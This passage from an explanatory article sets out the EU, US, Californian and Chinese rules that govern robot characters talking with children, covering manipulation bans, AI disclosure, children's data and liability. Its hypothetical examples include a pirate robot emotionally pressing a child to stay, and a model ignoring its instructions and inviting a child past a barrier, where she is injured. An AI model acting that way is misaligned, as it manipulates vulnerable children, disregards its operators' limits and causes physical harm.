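The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company doesn't intend this effect. Robot Today reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations.

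The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. If the pirate tells a four-year-old "I'll be so lonely if you go", the plea exploits her kindness and may change what she does, but staying two more minutes beside a robot would hardly count as significant harm. The ban would be easier to apply if the plea regularly separated small children from their families in a crowd, or persuaded them to climb a barrier.

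Ordinary sales talk comes under an older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. A park whose robot said "Ask Dad to take me home!" beside a shelf of pirate dolls would very probably break that rule, even if it caused no serious harm and whether a scriptwriter or a language model wrote the line.

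The AI Act's disclosure duty has applied since August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. They must provide this information clearly, no later than the first interaction. Visitors can see that the pirate is a robot, but they can't see whether software or a hidden person is composing its answers. According to the Act's introduction, providers should also take age into account if they intend the system for children. A sign at the entrance would inform most parents, but a four-year-old would need something like "I'm a robot, and a computer helps me talk."

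"High-risk" AI is subject to the strictest duties, such as managing risks throughout the system's life and providing for human oversight. Robot Today writes that humanoids in factories, hospitals and public spaces are widely expected to fall into this group, particularly in employment, critical infrastructure, education and care. A robot entertainer doesn't obviously belong to any of those fields. But if the pirate reads emotions from children's faces to choose its replies, that function would be high-risk under the Act's separate rule on emotion recognition.

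AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated machine that needs an independent assessment. A learned detector that stops the pirate robot when a child comes close might qualify. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this rule relies on machinery law, so the amusement-park exclusion could also keep the pirate's detector out of the high-risk category. If the same robot were in a museum, its detector could still be high-risk.

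The dates for these duties are unsettled. Robot Today gives August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Venues should check the current text of the Act before planning around these dates, which do not affect the ban on exploiting children.

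### Laws for toys and companions

The rules that deal most directly with talking machines and children often concern products for home use. EU toy law covers products intended for play by children under 14, and its current directive excludes automatic playing machines for public use. A new Toy Safety Regulation, which covers children's mental health as well as physical safety, took effect in January 2026, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until August 2030. These rules would apply to a talking pirate doll sold in a gift shop, but probably not to a full-sized robot pirate outside the shop.

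The standards make a similar distinction between toys and other robots. Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude robot toys, and UL 3300 excludes robots that the manufacturer identifies as toys and intends only for children's play. A company that gives the doll and the full-sized character the same language model could therefore have to satisfy two different sets of rules.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. New York's narrower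 law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.

Whether the Californian law covers the pirate could depend on what it remembers. If the system deletes each conversation when the family leaves, the pirate can hardly sustain a relationship. If the pirate recognises a girl with an annual pass and asks about her birthday party, it looks much more like a companion. Even if the law applies, a three-hour reminder is useless in a two-minute conversation, though the rules on sexual content and suicidal thoughts would be useful at any venue.

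In January 2026, another Californian bill, SB 867, proposed a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots. The bill concerned toys for sale, so it was not aimed at a robot that a park owns and operates.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Providers would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The details may have changed, so a Chinese venue should check the version now in force. The rule about leaving would be the most useful one for robot characters, because it would apply to a robot that asks another question each time a child says goodbye.

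### Children's recordings

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that run commercial websites or online services directed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting data from a child under 13. In most cases, the company has to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information, including recordings of the child's voice or image. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, also applies it to internet-connected toys.

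How the law applies to a robot in a crowded park is less settled. A robot pirate that sends children's speech to a cloud service raises the same privacy concerns as a connected toy, but consent is harder to obtain. A toy's owner can consent once, during set-up, while the robot meets hundreds of families a day and also hears children who are only walking past.

Under an exception for voice commands, a company may use a child's recorded voice to answer a request without prior parental consent if it deletes the recording immediately afterwards and uses it for nothing else. This suits a character that keeps no record of visitors. The deletion requirement conflicts with the advice to keep recordings for investigating faults, so a park that wants such logs would probably need parental consent, or would have to keep only transcripts without names and other personal details.

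Amendments to the COPPA rule, which most companies had to follow by April 2026, also cover biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and face templates. They require separate consent before a company shares a child's data for purposes not integral to the service, and the commission has stated that training AI is not integral. A park would therefore need separate consent, beyond a general tick box on a ticket form, before letting its model supplier train on the pirate's conversations with children.

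### Who answers for harm

Suppose a robot pirate calls "Come aboard!" to a girl behind a rope. She ducks under it, and the robot's waving arm hits her in the face. Several companies contributed to the accident, and each can blame the others.

| Party | What it controlled | Why it might have to pay | What it might argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, its limits and the manual | The arm could strike a child's face at a harmful speed | The manual ruled out use within reach of children |
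| Model supplier | The model that wrote the line | The model ignored instructions not to invite children closer | Its terms barred uses in which a fault could injure someone |
| Company that connected the model to the robot | The instructions, the filter and the link between speech and movement | The system never checked whether the way was clear | The park changed the settings |
| Park or its contractor | The rope, the staff and the decision to open | A rope won't stop a small child, and no attendant was near | Staff followed the manual, and the fault was hidden |

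The model supplier's argument is realistic. Google DeepMind, for example, forbids safety-critical uses of its robot planning model. Such terms can shift the cost between companies, but they don't necessarily stop an injured child, who never agreed to them, from making a claim.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole robot, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. This might apply to a company that turns a general-purpose humanoid into a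 talking pirate.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a child who cries for a few hours would have no claim, though one who has nightmares for months might. Robots already on the market come under the older rules, which are less clear about software.

A venue can be liable even if the robot has no defect, because it controls the place. In England, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires occupiers to expect children to be less careful than adults, so a park would struggle to defend itself by arguing that a child should have stayed behind a rope barrier. China's Civil Code requires those who run entertainment venues and other public places to take reasonable care of people's safety. It also generally makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work.

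The Xiangyang accident shows how these duties can overlap, because it involved a contractor's employee, a museum and a robot made by Unitree. It was settled privately, so it does not show how a court would have divided the cost. If a language model had chosen the kick, the dispute would have involved at least one more company.

In the United States, liability depends largely on state law, and courts are still deciding how to treat a language model's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose companion app was used at home, over defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled. That distinction could be hard to apply to a robot that says "Come aboard!" while its arm is moving, because the sentence is harmless by itself and the harm comes from combining it with the movement.

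A family seeking compensation will need evidence that only the companies hold, whoever is liable. Under the new EU product liability directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A park that normally deletes recordings within days should therefore keep the full log of any session in which someone is hurt, including the motor commands.
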